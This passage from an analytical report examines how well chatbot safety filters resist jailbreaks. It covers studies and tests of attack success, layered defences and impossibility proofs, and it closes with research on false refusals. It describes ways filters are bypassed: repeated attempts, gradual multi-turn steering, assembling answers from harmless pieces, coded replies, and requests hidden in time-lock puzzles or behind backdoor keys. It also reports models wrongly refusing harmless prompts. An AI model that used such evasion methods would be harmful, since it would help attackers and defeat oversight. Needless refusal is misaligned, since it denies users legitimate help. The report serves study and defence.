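Real attempts are not independent, and the results from Bayoumi and colleagues show roughly how far off the formula is. On Qwen with no added defence, 34.0% of single attempts from the fixed list succeeded. The formula predicts that ten attempts would succeed on about 98% of the requests, but the attacker succeeded on 74.3%. On Llama, the formula predicts about 91%, and the attacker succeeded on 47.7%. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker wrote its own prompts, but its first attempts succeeded about as often as the prompts on the list.

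The likely explanation is that some requests get past a model's guardrails easily and others almost never do, which an average success rate doesn't show. If so, after ten failed attempts at one request, the eleventh will probably fail too.

Attackers might also learn from each refusal, which would make the formula's estimate too low. Bayoumi and colleagues tested this on 100 requests by hiding the replies from the attacker and telling it only that it had failed. The attacker still succeeded on 70 requests against undefended Qwen, compared with 72 when it could read the replies. Against the strongest defence it succeeded on 41 instead of 48, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from trying again, so a company would get little protection from making its refusals vaguer.

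### When layers help

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their errors are independent. The combined miss rate is the first filter's miss rate times the share of those misses that the second filter also misses. If the second filter misses half of the attacks that got past the first, 5% of all attacks get through, not 1%.

Bayoumi and colleagues built a layered defence that combines spotlighting with a safety reminder. The model then rereads its own answer in a fresh context, without the user's message, and withholds it if it seems harmful. On Qwen, 34.0% of attacks from the fixed list succeeded with no defence, 20.3% with spotlighting alone and 23.3% with the reminder alone. With both, 18.3% succeeded, compared with the roughly 14% expected if each had kept its full proportional effect. Adding the reminder to spotlighting therefore helped very little.

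Rereading the answer cut the rate from 18.3% to 9.7%. The two input defences depend on the model following an extra instruction while it reads the attacker's text, and an argument that defeats one tends to defeat the other. The check on the answer doesn't have that weakness because it doesn't include the attacker's message.

Failures were also correlated in the attacks with ten attempts. Of the requests that got past spotlighting on Qwen, 73% also got past the self-reminder, compared with 60% of all requests. If the failures had been independent, the first figure would also have been about 60%, so the correlation is weaker than the 73% alone suggests.

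With ten attempts, the attacker bypassed the full set of layers on 45.0% of requests on Qwen and 11.7% on Llama. On Llama, the layered defence was not clearly better than the self-reminder alone. Because the model acts as its own reviewer, the defence is limited by the model's ability to recognise harm.

The layered defense also refused more harmless requests. On harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The input instructions caused most of these false refusals. The answer check, which was the most useful layer, caused 16 of the 49 on Qwen and four of the 64 on Llama.

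The order of layers matters as well. In an earlier version, a filter screened each request first, and only those it flagged as risky went through the other layers. The filter cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks on that design. The researchers dropped the filter and applied every layer to every request. The two-stage filters at Anthropic and Google have the same weak point, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags.

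### Tests of chatbots people use

The studies above mostly used research set-ups. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four popular products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which became public in November, reports that investigators got information for planning an attack from all four, in under 12 hours each. Two of the products helped plan a bombing, and two helped plan an attack on the electrical grid.

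*AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four products. They then improvised, basing each message on the previous answer, and got what they wanted. All four companies would have received a perfect score on a test that used only the prewritten prompts.

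In every case the safeguards refused, removed information or suspended an account, but GAO says it bypassed them with common techniques. One company suspended the investigators' account only after the testing had ended.

Brinsa reports that OpenAI later reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and told GAO that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of about 0.9% per response. GAO judged the conversation as a whole and counted it as a failure. Both assessments can be right because a plan can consist largely of answers that look acceptable individually.

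ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the test only once on each of the four platforms, with a randomly assigned scenario, and did not disclose which product gave which result. The results therefore can't support a ranking of the companies or an estimate of the success rate. Even if each run had only a 50% chance of working, all four would work one time in 16. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their attack, the totals stayed the same but about a quarter of the requests changed outcome, so a single run is weak evidence about any one product. The four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

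The test showed that people without a specialist laboratory could get past the safeguards of four leading products with a day or two of work. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Cisco researchers bypassed the guardrails on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering conversations towards biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Across 15 models from five companies, the attack success rate ranged from 8% to 88%. Amy Chang, who leads this research at Cisco, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. The article gives no rates for individual models and does not explain what Cisco counted as a success, so the rates may not be comparable with those in other studies. Still,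 such a wide range under one method is hard to explain if all guardrails are about equally weak.

Some chatbots gave harmful help even when testers used no bypass technique. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN in November and December 2025 to test ten chatbots using accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes 18 scenarios in which the supposed boys were planning school shootings, assassinations or bombings. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%.

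Much of this assistance was information anyone can find elsewhere, such as a campus map or the address of a party's headquarters. The chatbots failed by continuing to help a user whose violent purpose should have been clear. That was not a bypass, and it provides little evidence about whether a strong filter can withstand attack. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test.

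### The cost of finding a bypass

Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented attempt to make bypasses difficult. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which starts from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is harmful and which is permitted. A language model uses the rules to generate large numbers of training examples for two filters, one for requests and one for answers. Anthropic can therefore respond to a new threat by rewriting the rules and retraining the filters. The answer filter provides much of the protection against universal jailbreaks, and the request filter looks for attempts to get round the answer filter.

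Testers spent thousands of hours attacking that version. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of attacks on its successor. They gave testers eight forbidden questions and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak only if it obtained answers to all eight, each about as detailed as an unprotected model would give. No attack on the final system met this standard. The new design is also practical to run on all traffic because it needs a fortieth of the computing power of the baseline, a single combined filter.

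This is a much better result than any of the 12 defences achieved against Nasr and colleagues, but the test was narrower. An attack that gets five good answers, or eight vague ones, does not count as a universal jailbreak under that standard, though five good answers might be enough for someone. Testers also found two serious bypasses in the combined filter, compared with the roughly four expected at the older filters' rate. Those numbers are too small to show that the combined filter really halved the rate.

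Outside testers have found bypasses more quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives the times as ten minutes and seven hours. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says these were the times needed to find a universal jailbreak.

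The increase applies only to certain subjects. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. A well-defended model can therefore be jailbroken in ten minutes or only after hours of expert work, depending on what the testers ask for. He also found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

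More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. Davies found that a model's general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (an *R*² of 0.097). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI attributes most of the difference to the effort and resources that companies put into their defences. This fits the wide spread in the Cisco results and counts against the claim that all filters are brittle by nature, since some of the weak results seem to reflect companies that have not put much effort into their defences.

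Seven hours of an expert's time is still not very much. An amateur might need far longer or give up, but once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it until the company notices and repairs the gap. Making jailbreaks hard to find is therefore most useful to a company that also watches for new ones and blocks them quickly.

Automation could again reduce the effort needed to find jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies's times predate that announcement, and running a program for an hour usually costs less than hiring an expert for an hour.

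### From a bypass to real harm

The right measure depends on the kind of harm. If a filter stops 90% of attempts to write fraudulent emails, it probably prevents a lot of fraud, even though determined criminals get through. For an attack that could kill many people, one success may be enough, so the success rate after many attempts matters more. Even then, the attacker needs an answer that is correct and adds something to what is already available.

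Most bypass tests stop well before that point. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, an attack succeeded if it made a simulated agent take an action such as sending an email. HarmBench uses a language model to judge whether an answer is an example of the forbidden behaviour. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool such automatic judges, so they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

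GAO did more than the others to check whether plans were viable. According to Brinsa, its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an expert from an association of electric companies, photographed suggested materials and visited suggested locations. They called a plan viable if a person could probably carry it out, whether or not the attack would succeed. They built nothing, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step.

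GAO also says the information was not new. In its view, the products' contribution was to turn scattered information into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. This time saving is the closest these tests come to measuring added harm. A firmer estimate would need a second group attempting the same task with an ordinary search engine.

Real cases are harder to interpret than test results. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also reports that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with the help of Anthropic's model. The Next Web describes hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade. Experts judged some of the answers dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. An accurate answer to a stranger's question about poison is a serious guardrail failure,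 but a jailbreak test can't establish whether the stranger meant to use the information. That requires a police investigation.

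## Whether a filter could in principle catch everything

Tests can show that a particular filter fails, but they can't rule out a better one that never would. Several computer scientists have tried to prove whether such a filter is possible, and other researchers already treat the answer as known. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) write that a filter that has to recognise meaning "cannot be made complete". They have an interest in this claim because they designed a rule-checking system that avoids such filters. The claim is false if taken literally, since a filter that blocks everything misses nothing. The proofs cover filters that must also let harmless text through, and each depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real product.

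### Predicting what a program will do

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that no output filter can always decide correctly whether code written by a chatbot is malicious. They relied on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about yes-or-no questions on what a program does. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single method can answer correctly for every program.

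To prove the theorem, one can take any program, run it where it can affect nothing else, and add a harmful step that begins only if the program finishes. The combined program does harm only if the original one eventually stops. A perfect detector of harmful programs could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can do that for every program. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

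Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, because it assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length. They use it as a guide to how hard the problem is, and point to antivirus software, whose makers have struggled for decades to predict what hostile programs will do. The comparison is fair, but people still find antivirus software worth running, so an imperfect filter can still be useful. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that refuses any code it can't verify, though such a filter would reject a lot of harmless code.

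*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI systems much more widely. McCann works at Mashin, Inc., which publishes the computer-checked proofs for the kind of design he recommends, so he has a commercial reason to find filters inadequate. The theorem fits his main subject, agents that write and run programs, reasonably well, because nobody can always tell whether an arbitrary program written by an agent will break a rule. McCann adds that even for an agent with limited memory and a fixed set of tools, the number of possible action sequences grows too quickly to check them all.

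Rice's theorem applies poorly to ordinary filters. A filter reads one finite text, such as a request or a reply, and the number of texts below any given length is finite. If each text is either harmful or harmless, a complete list of the harmful ones would be a correct filter. Nobody could write that list, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows about 10<sup>500</sup> messages of 100 units. But this obstacle is practical and doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

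McCann is inconsistent about whether Rice's theorem applies to filters. Early in the paper, he lists judging an arbitrary output among the things the theorem rules out. Later, he writes that filters sidestep the theorem by checking outputs one at a time, but face a separate problem because nobody can formally specify what "harmful" means in ordinary language. The later passage is better because it treats the difficulty as one of specification, which more computing power would not help with.

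Dual-use requests allow a much simpler argument than Rice's theorem. If a security engineer and a thief ask the same question, a filter that reads only the question must either let the thief's request through or block the engineer's. McCann's conclusion that no filter can catch every violation without false alarms is therefore right for requests like these. His evidence for the broader claim is that people have bypassed every filter deployed at scale, which does not prove that a perfect filter is impossible.

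Hyland-Wood and colleagues distinguish questions about meaning that a program can always answer from those it can't. A program can reliably check which tool an agent called, on whose behalf and how many times before, but not whether a message the agent was allowed to send is misleading. They say their own system doesn't check for this.

### Coded replies and assembled answers

Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that doesn't need unlimited memory. It assumes that a model can write its reply in any reversible code the user describes, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.

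Any permitted reply stands for a forbidden text under some code. The filter has no information about which codes the user has, so it can't distinguish an innocent reply from a disguised one, and by the second assumption it should block both. The same reasoning applies to every other reply, so the filter must block either all replies or none.

The proof allows even a code in which the user decides in advance that "The train leaves at noon" stands for an entire bomb recipe. But the user's codebook would then already contain the recipe, so the model would contribute nothing. Glukhov and colleagues accept that an attacker would normally need a code that works on replies the attacker hasn't seen, such as encryption. Encrypted text usually looks like nonsense, which a filter can block.

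The filter in the proof also sees only the reply. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, acknowledges that the all-or-nothing result does not strictly apply to a filter that sees both the user's request and the reply. Anthropic has since switched to this type of filter. Codes can still get past it, but it can react to the user's instructions for making one.

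The remaining argument in both versions is that a user can assemble a forbidden output from permitted ones. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. They note that Isaac Asimov described something similar in his fiction, in which several robots, each forbidden to harm people, together poison someone by performing tasks that look innocent. Decomposition attacks, which other researchers later tested, use the same idea.

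Even if the filter permitted only two different replies, a user could let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and ask for a forbidden document one binary digit at a time, each in a new conversation. So only a system that always gives the same reply is sure to leak nothing. But a single page of 3,000 characters, at eight binary digits per character, would take 24,000 conversations. The requests would also have to get past any input filter, and Glukhov and colleagues say the attack assumes a fairly permissive one.

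More realistic mosaics need fewer pieces but more knowledge from the user, who has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet has in a sense supplied the parts of every forbidden document, but those parts are useless to someone who doesn't already know what the document says. How much a mosaic helps an attacker therefore depends on the project, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend assessing the risk case by case.

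They do describe one kind of filter that can give guarantees, which allows only replies from a list approved in advance. This turns the model into something like a large lookup table and removes most of what people want from a chatbot. Even then, someone would have to check what users could build by combining the approved replies.

### A filter with less time than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that, in real products, filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect. Running a second model of the same size on every message would roughly double a company's costs. The revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of Llama Guard 4, a recent Meta filter with about 12 billion weights, far fewer than the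 leading chatbots have.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. Using more computers doesn't speed this up, because each step needs the result of the one before. Ball and colleagues prove that an attacker could hide a harmful request inside such a puzzle and make the result look like an ordinary harmless message. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and process the request, but the filter has to return a result before it could solve it.

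The theorem covers any sufficiently varied source of harmless requests. For each such source, there is some model, and some source of disguised harmful requests that work on that model, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. Such a filter must block both kinds of request at practically the same rate. If it blocks one in a thousand harmless requests, it also blocks only about one in a thousand disguised ones. Sending suspicious messages to a slower second filter would not help, because the first filter would be hardly more likely to flag a disguised request than a harmless one.

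The theorem also covers some filters that rewrite each request to try to destroy anything hidden in it. Ball and colleagues prove that the hidden request can survive any rewriting that a good watermark would survive. A watermark is a hidden statistical mark that identifies a text as the work of a particular model. The 2025 version also covers a sabotaged model that shares a secret key with the attacker. In that case, no efficient filter can detect the attacker's requests, even if it uses more computing time than the model.

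The weakest point is the phrase "some model". Ball and colleagues built their model for the proof, with a special mode in which it looks for a puzzle, solves it and obeys what it finds. In 2025 they conceded that this behaviour may be "contrived", but argued that a filter supplied by an outsider, such as a regulator or a security firm, has to work with whatever model it is attached to, so a single counterexample is enough. They also cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, which exploited a weakness that experts had thought artificial.

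The reply is convincing if the buyer of a filter can't inspect the model. But a company that guards its own model needs a filter only for that model and can check how the model behaves. Still, the company can't dismiss the idea as pure theory, since much cruder disguises based on the same principle have worked in small tests on commercial models.

The theorem also does not cover two kinds of filter that companies already use. The first checks the model's output. In the proof about requests, the model answers the hidden request in ordinary language, so a program that reads the answer might still catch it. The second reads the model's internal activity, as some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters do. Ball and colleagues consider only filters outside the model. Once the model has worked out the hidden request, its internal activity may reveal it, and a filter that reuses the model's calculations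 can need little extra computation. Nobody has proved that such filters are reliable, and Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee it.

Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It relies on an unusual definition of harm, based on an answer's long-term effects in the world. Working out those effects may take far more time than either the model or the filter has. Their example of a harm that is hard to see is a business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain kinds of client.

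That may be a worry about advice from very capable systems, but it has little to do with a criminal who asks a chatbot for instructions. In the proof, the model hides the harmful content inside its answer behind a lock that takes far longer to open than the answer took to write. A person who wanted the content would have to open the lock too. Ball and colleagues say that if harm is easy to recognise in an answer, an output filter is trivial to build.

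From these results they argue that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment, meaning that attaching a weaker judge to a powerful model can't make it safe. They also argue that if the judge is as powerful as the model, someone has to make sure the judge is safe, and might as well use it in place of the model. The first claim follows from the theorem, at least in the worst case. The second is less persuasive, because a company could have good reasons to train two equally capable models, one to do the work and one only to check it. They advise companies to spend as much on safety as on capability, and say that government auditors should be able to inspect a model's internals. The advice may be sensible, but a proof about one artificial model can't establish how much a company should spend.

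### Whether the cryptography still holds

All of this depends on time-lock puzzles existing, and nobody has proved that they do. Ball and colleagues also assume the existence of one-way functions, calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Proving that one-way functions exist would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes that question as still open and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

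Some related assumptions have recently been disproved. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time of at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup>, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is a fixed positive number. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm faster than this for large *n*, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Ball and colleagues don't rely on that hypothesis, and the new algorithm is still far too slow to settle P versus NP.

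The oldest time-lock puzzle uses the same kind of number as the RSA encryption system, the product of two large secret primes. To open the puzzle, a computer must square a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by that product. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. The puzzle is therefore safe only if nobody else can find the primes quickly and no other shortcut exists.

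It is unclear whether RSA itself is still secure. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive systems to replace older encryption immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which systems are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the agency's wording that the problem is with a common size of elliptic curve, which is used in a rival to RSA, and that RSA might be fine for now. But in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed on the findings and tells people to assume that RSA is affected too.

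Even a break in RSA might not help the filter, because an attacker can choose new primes for every puzzle. The filter would have to find them from scratch each time, in the second or so before it must decide. An attack that takes a week would be disastrous for banks but too slow for the filter to use.

Ball and colleagues also cite puzzles that don't use RSA. Some are based on a version of learning with errors, which involves solving a large set of equations that contain small random mistakes. Anthropic announced an attack on certain forms of this problem in November. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack applies only to forms with extra algebraic structure and needs a large quantum computer. Anthropic reported no better attack on the unstructured forms, and the group thinks some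 of Anthropic's other findings make those forms more trustworthy. The assumptions behind the theorem therefore still appear to hold, though they look less secure than they did a year ago. If they all failed, the proof would fail too, but existing filters would work no better.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

These results support the claim that no filter can catch everything harmful and let through everything harmless. They do not establish that attacks are easy or common, or that a successful one does much harm. An impossibility proof needs only one case that defeats the filter, and that case can be extremely rare or hard to produce.

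Recent work on algorithms contains examples of this gap. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis beats older methods on large enough puzzles, but Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that it will never beat the software people use for such puzzles. CIRG estimates that Anthropic's attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations against the weakest settings of the current US standards, so the older attacks remain better, though they are also hopelessly slow. The Ethereum theft is a warning that a theoretical weakness can also matter in practice. People have to try to exploit a weakness to find out whether it does.

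The proofs also do little to explain the failures testers have found so far. A theorem about every possible filter applies equally to good and bad ones, so it can't explain why a jailbreak takes ten minutes on one model and seven hours on another. Most of the bypasses exploited ordinary faults, such as training data with too little variety or a filter that checked the wrong sentence. Developers have fixed some of these faults, which is consistent with the proofs.

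The usual reply to impossibility arguments is that locks and spam filters are imperfect too, and people are right to use them. A burglar with enough time can open almost any front door, but most burglars don't have the time or the skill. Ball and colleagues mention that computer scientists once used similar puzzles against spam, making the sender's computer do a small calculation for each message. Anyone could still send one message, but sending a million would take a lot of computing. Glukhov and colleagues come close to the same view in their 2024 version, where they write that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases reliably, and that demanding a guarantee may be "overly conservative". They don't extend this to coded replies and mosaics, which they think attackers could use reliably.

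The comparison with locks works better for fraud than for harms where a single success could be catastrophic. It also understates how easily bypasses spread, because other people can copy a universal jailbreak, whereas picking one lock doesn't open the neighbours' doors. McCann accepts that several imperfect layers can be safe enough for many uses, and stresses the need for guarantees where one failure would be severe, as in medical decisions or controlling infrastructure. But he wants every system that acts in the world to start with limits on what an AI agent can do, regardless of what the agent writes, and to add filters to those limits.

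## Why stricter filters block harmless requests

If 100 of every million requests are harmful, as in the earlier example, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one block in 106 is correct. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless requests, it would block about 500 of them, and about one block in six would be correct. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested stayed within that 0.05% rate on real traffic.

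More generally, suppose a share *q* of requests is harmful, and the filter blocks a share *c* of the harmful requests and a share *f* of the harmless ones. The share of blocks that are correct is then *qc* / (*qc* + (1 − *q*)*f*). If one request in 10,000 is harmful, *f* has to fall to about one in 10,000 for even half of the blocks to be correct.

When a company raises a filter's threshold, the filter misses more harmful texts. How many more depends on how well its scores separate harmful texts from harmless ones. The table below shows this for the same million requests, assuming for simplicity that the scores for harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of the same width.

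| Filter and threshold | Harmful requests blocked, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 999,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter, strict | 99 | about 50,000 |
| Original filter, middle | 95 | 9,999 |
| Original filter, lenient | 75 | about 500 |
| More accurate filter | 95 | about 500 |

Moving the original filter from the middle threshold to the strict one stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. The change is worth making only if missing one harmful request is at least 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That ratio is hard to defend for a phishing email but easy to defend for serious help with a biological weapon, so a company can reasonably be much stricter about some subjects than others. The more accurate filter catches as many harmful requests as the original does at its middle threshold, but blocks only a twentieth as many harmless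 ones.

### What the benchmarks measured

Two benchmarks from 2024 made false refusals easier to measure. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that look similar, and OR-Bench collects harmless prompts that resemble dangerous requests. One XSTest prompt is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, refused to answer and warned against harming any living being, "including a Python process".

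Researchers mostly used these benchmarks to count only false refusals, so a model that answers everything gets a perfect score. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both false refusals and unsafe answers in 21 open-weight models. They used XSTest, OR-Bench and two collections of prompts about demographic groups, and had a language model sort more than seven million replies into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers.

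Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones (*r* = −0.03). On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and gave unsafe answers to 30%. Both rates were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Airavata, a model built for Indian languages, refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones.

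The correlation is across different models, some of which distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better than others do, like the two filters in the table above. Within a single model, a looser threshold still lets more harmful requests through in exchange for blocking fewer harmless ones. But the audit is good evidence against judging a model's safety by how often it refuses.

The audit measured unsafe answers much less reliably than false refusals. When a second language model repeated the sorting, the two judges agreed almost perfectly on false refusals (*r* = 0.99) but not on unsafe answers (*r* = 0.36). One judge found unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B ten times as often as the other. This noise pushes any correlation towards zero, so the true relationship between the two errors could be somewhat stronger than the audit suggests.

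Refusal rates also depended heavily on the benchmark. Airavata refused 41% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.6% of those in XSTest. Four of the models refused none of XSTest's harmless prompts, so its scores no longer distinguish the better models from one another.

Developers can evidently change a model's behaviour a good deal between versions. In Al Hasan and Biswas's OR-Bench results, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.7%, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B refused 0.3% but gave more unsafe answers. These figures fit poorly with their conclusion that each family of models behaves in much the same way from one version to the next.

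Models also refused harmless prompts about some groups more often than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with about 9% for the whole collection. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish. Safety training had apparently taught these models to treat the name of a group as a warning sign.

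### Stock refusals in the training data

Models may learn such warning signs from the wording of refusals in their training data. A typical safety example pairs a harmful request with a reply that opens with a stock apology and then explains what is wrong with the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the apology from the explanation to find out which causes false refusals.

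The researchers trained four small models, none with earlier safety training, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples each. The safety examples always used the same harmful requests, but the replies contained only the stock refusal, only the explanation, or both. They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones containing alarming words.

Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts when its training replies contained both parts, and 71% when they contained only the explanation. The share rose to 80% when each explanation named the specific problem, such as counterfeiting money, instead of referring to "this kind of behavior". The other models Kim and Kim tested showed the same pattern.

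The researchers argue that because the stock apology always comes first and hardly varies, the model can learn to produce it as soon as an alarming word appears, without working out what the user wants. Further tests support this. Moving the apology to the end of the training replies raised the share of safe prompts answered from 39% to 60%. Replacing the apology with "Thank you for asking!" gave only 44%, although that phrase has nothing to do with refusing. In another test, the researchers added the apology only to replies to requests containing "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless requests with that word, down from 88%, while its answers to requests with "kill" or "steal" hardly changed.

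Feng and colleagues had found that stock refusals mislead filters in the opposite direction, because the filters treated the phrases as a sign that an answer was safe. In both cases, the training examples let a program get the right result by detecting a phrase instead of analysing what the text meant.

The improvement came with a slight loss of safety. On one set of direct harmful requests, Llama's compliance rose from 2% to 6% with explanations alone, and Mistral-7B's rose from 0% to 6%. On four sets of jailbreak prompts, the average barely changed for either model. Kim and Kim used small models and only a few hundred safety examples, so the effect on a large commercial model could be quite different.

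### Partial answers instead of refusals

A better-trained model still has to choose between answering and refusing, and for dual-use requests both choices can be wrong. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used to train GPT-5 to give partial answers. The paper illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical figures about igniting fireworks material. OpenAI's earlier model, o3, answered in full when the request looked like an engineering exercise but refused when the wording was blunter.

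The new method, called safe completions, scores the model's reply instead of relying on a guess about the user's intent. During training, each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is *h* × *s*. A reply can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting a safe alternative.

Suppose the security engineer from the earlier examples asks for working code that exploits a flaw. A full answer might get *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0, and a bare refusal might get *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the flaw and how to fix it, but leaves out the exploit code, might get *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training would therefore push the model towards the partial answer.

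Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe completions gave fewer unsafe answers than the other to dual-use requests, and about as many to harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 did better than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

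OpenAI's automatic grader always gave a bare refusal the lowest of four helpfulness scores and a refusal with some safety advice the next one up, so some of the improvement follows from how the scale works. The human reviewers provide better evidence because they chose the more helpful of two replies. In the controlled comparison, they preferred the new method's reply 53% of the time and the old method's 30%, and the rest were ties. They also rated 90% of the new replies safe, compared with 87% of the old ones.

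The new models' unsafe answers tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers had a moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

But safe completions did not solve the problem for ordinary ChatGPT users. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release. Some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

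Partial answers also can't help people who legitimately need the missing details, such as a professional tester with permission to attack a network. *ALTSTEER* (August 2026) is a more modest method that adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to a model's refusals without changing whether it refuses. This makes false refusals less annoying but doesn't prevent them.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

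Anthropic accepted a high rate of false refusals when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In April it had given an earlier model of the same class only to selected cyber defenders and makers of critical software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was the first model of that class released to the general public. A version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went only to trusted partners.

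Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the company sets its filter to block, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model. It reduces missed harms and also weakens jailbreaks, because an attack that gets only slightly past the filter may unlock only the harmless requests in the margin.

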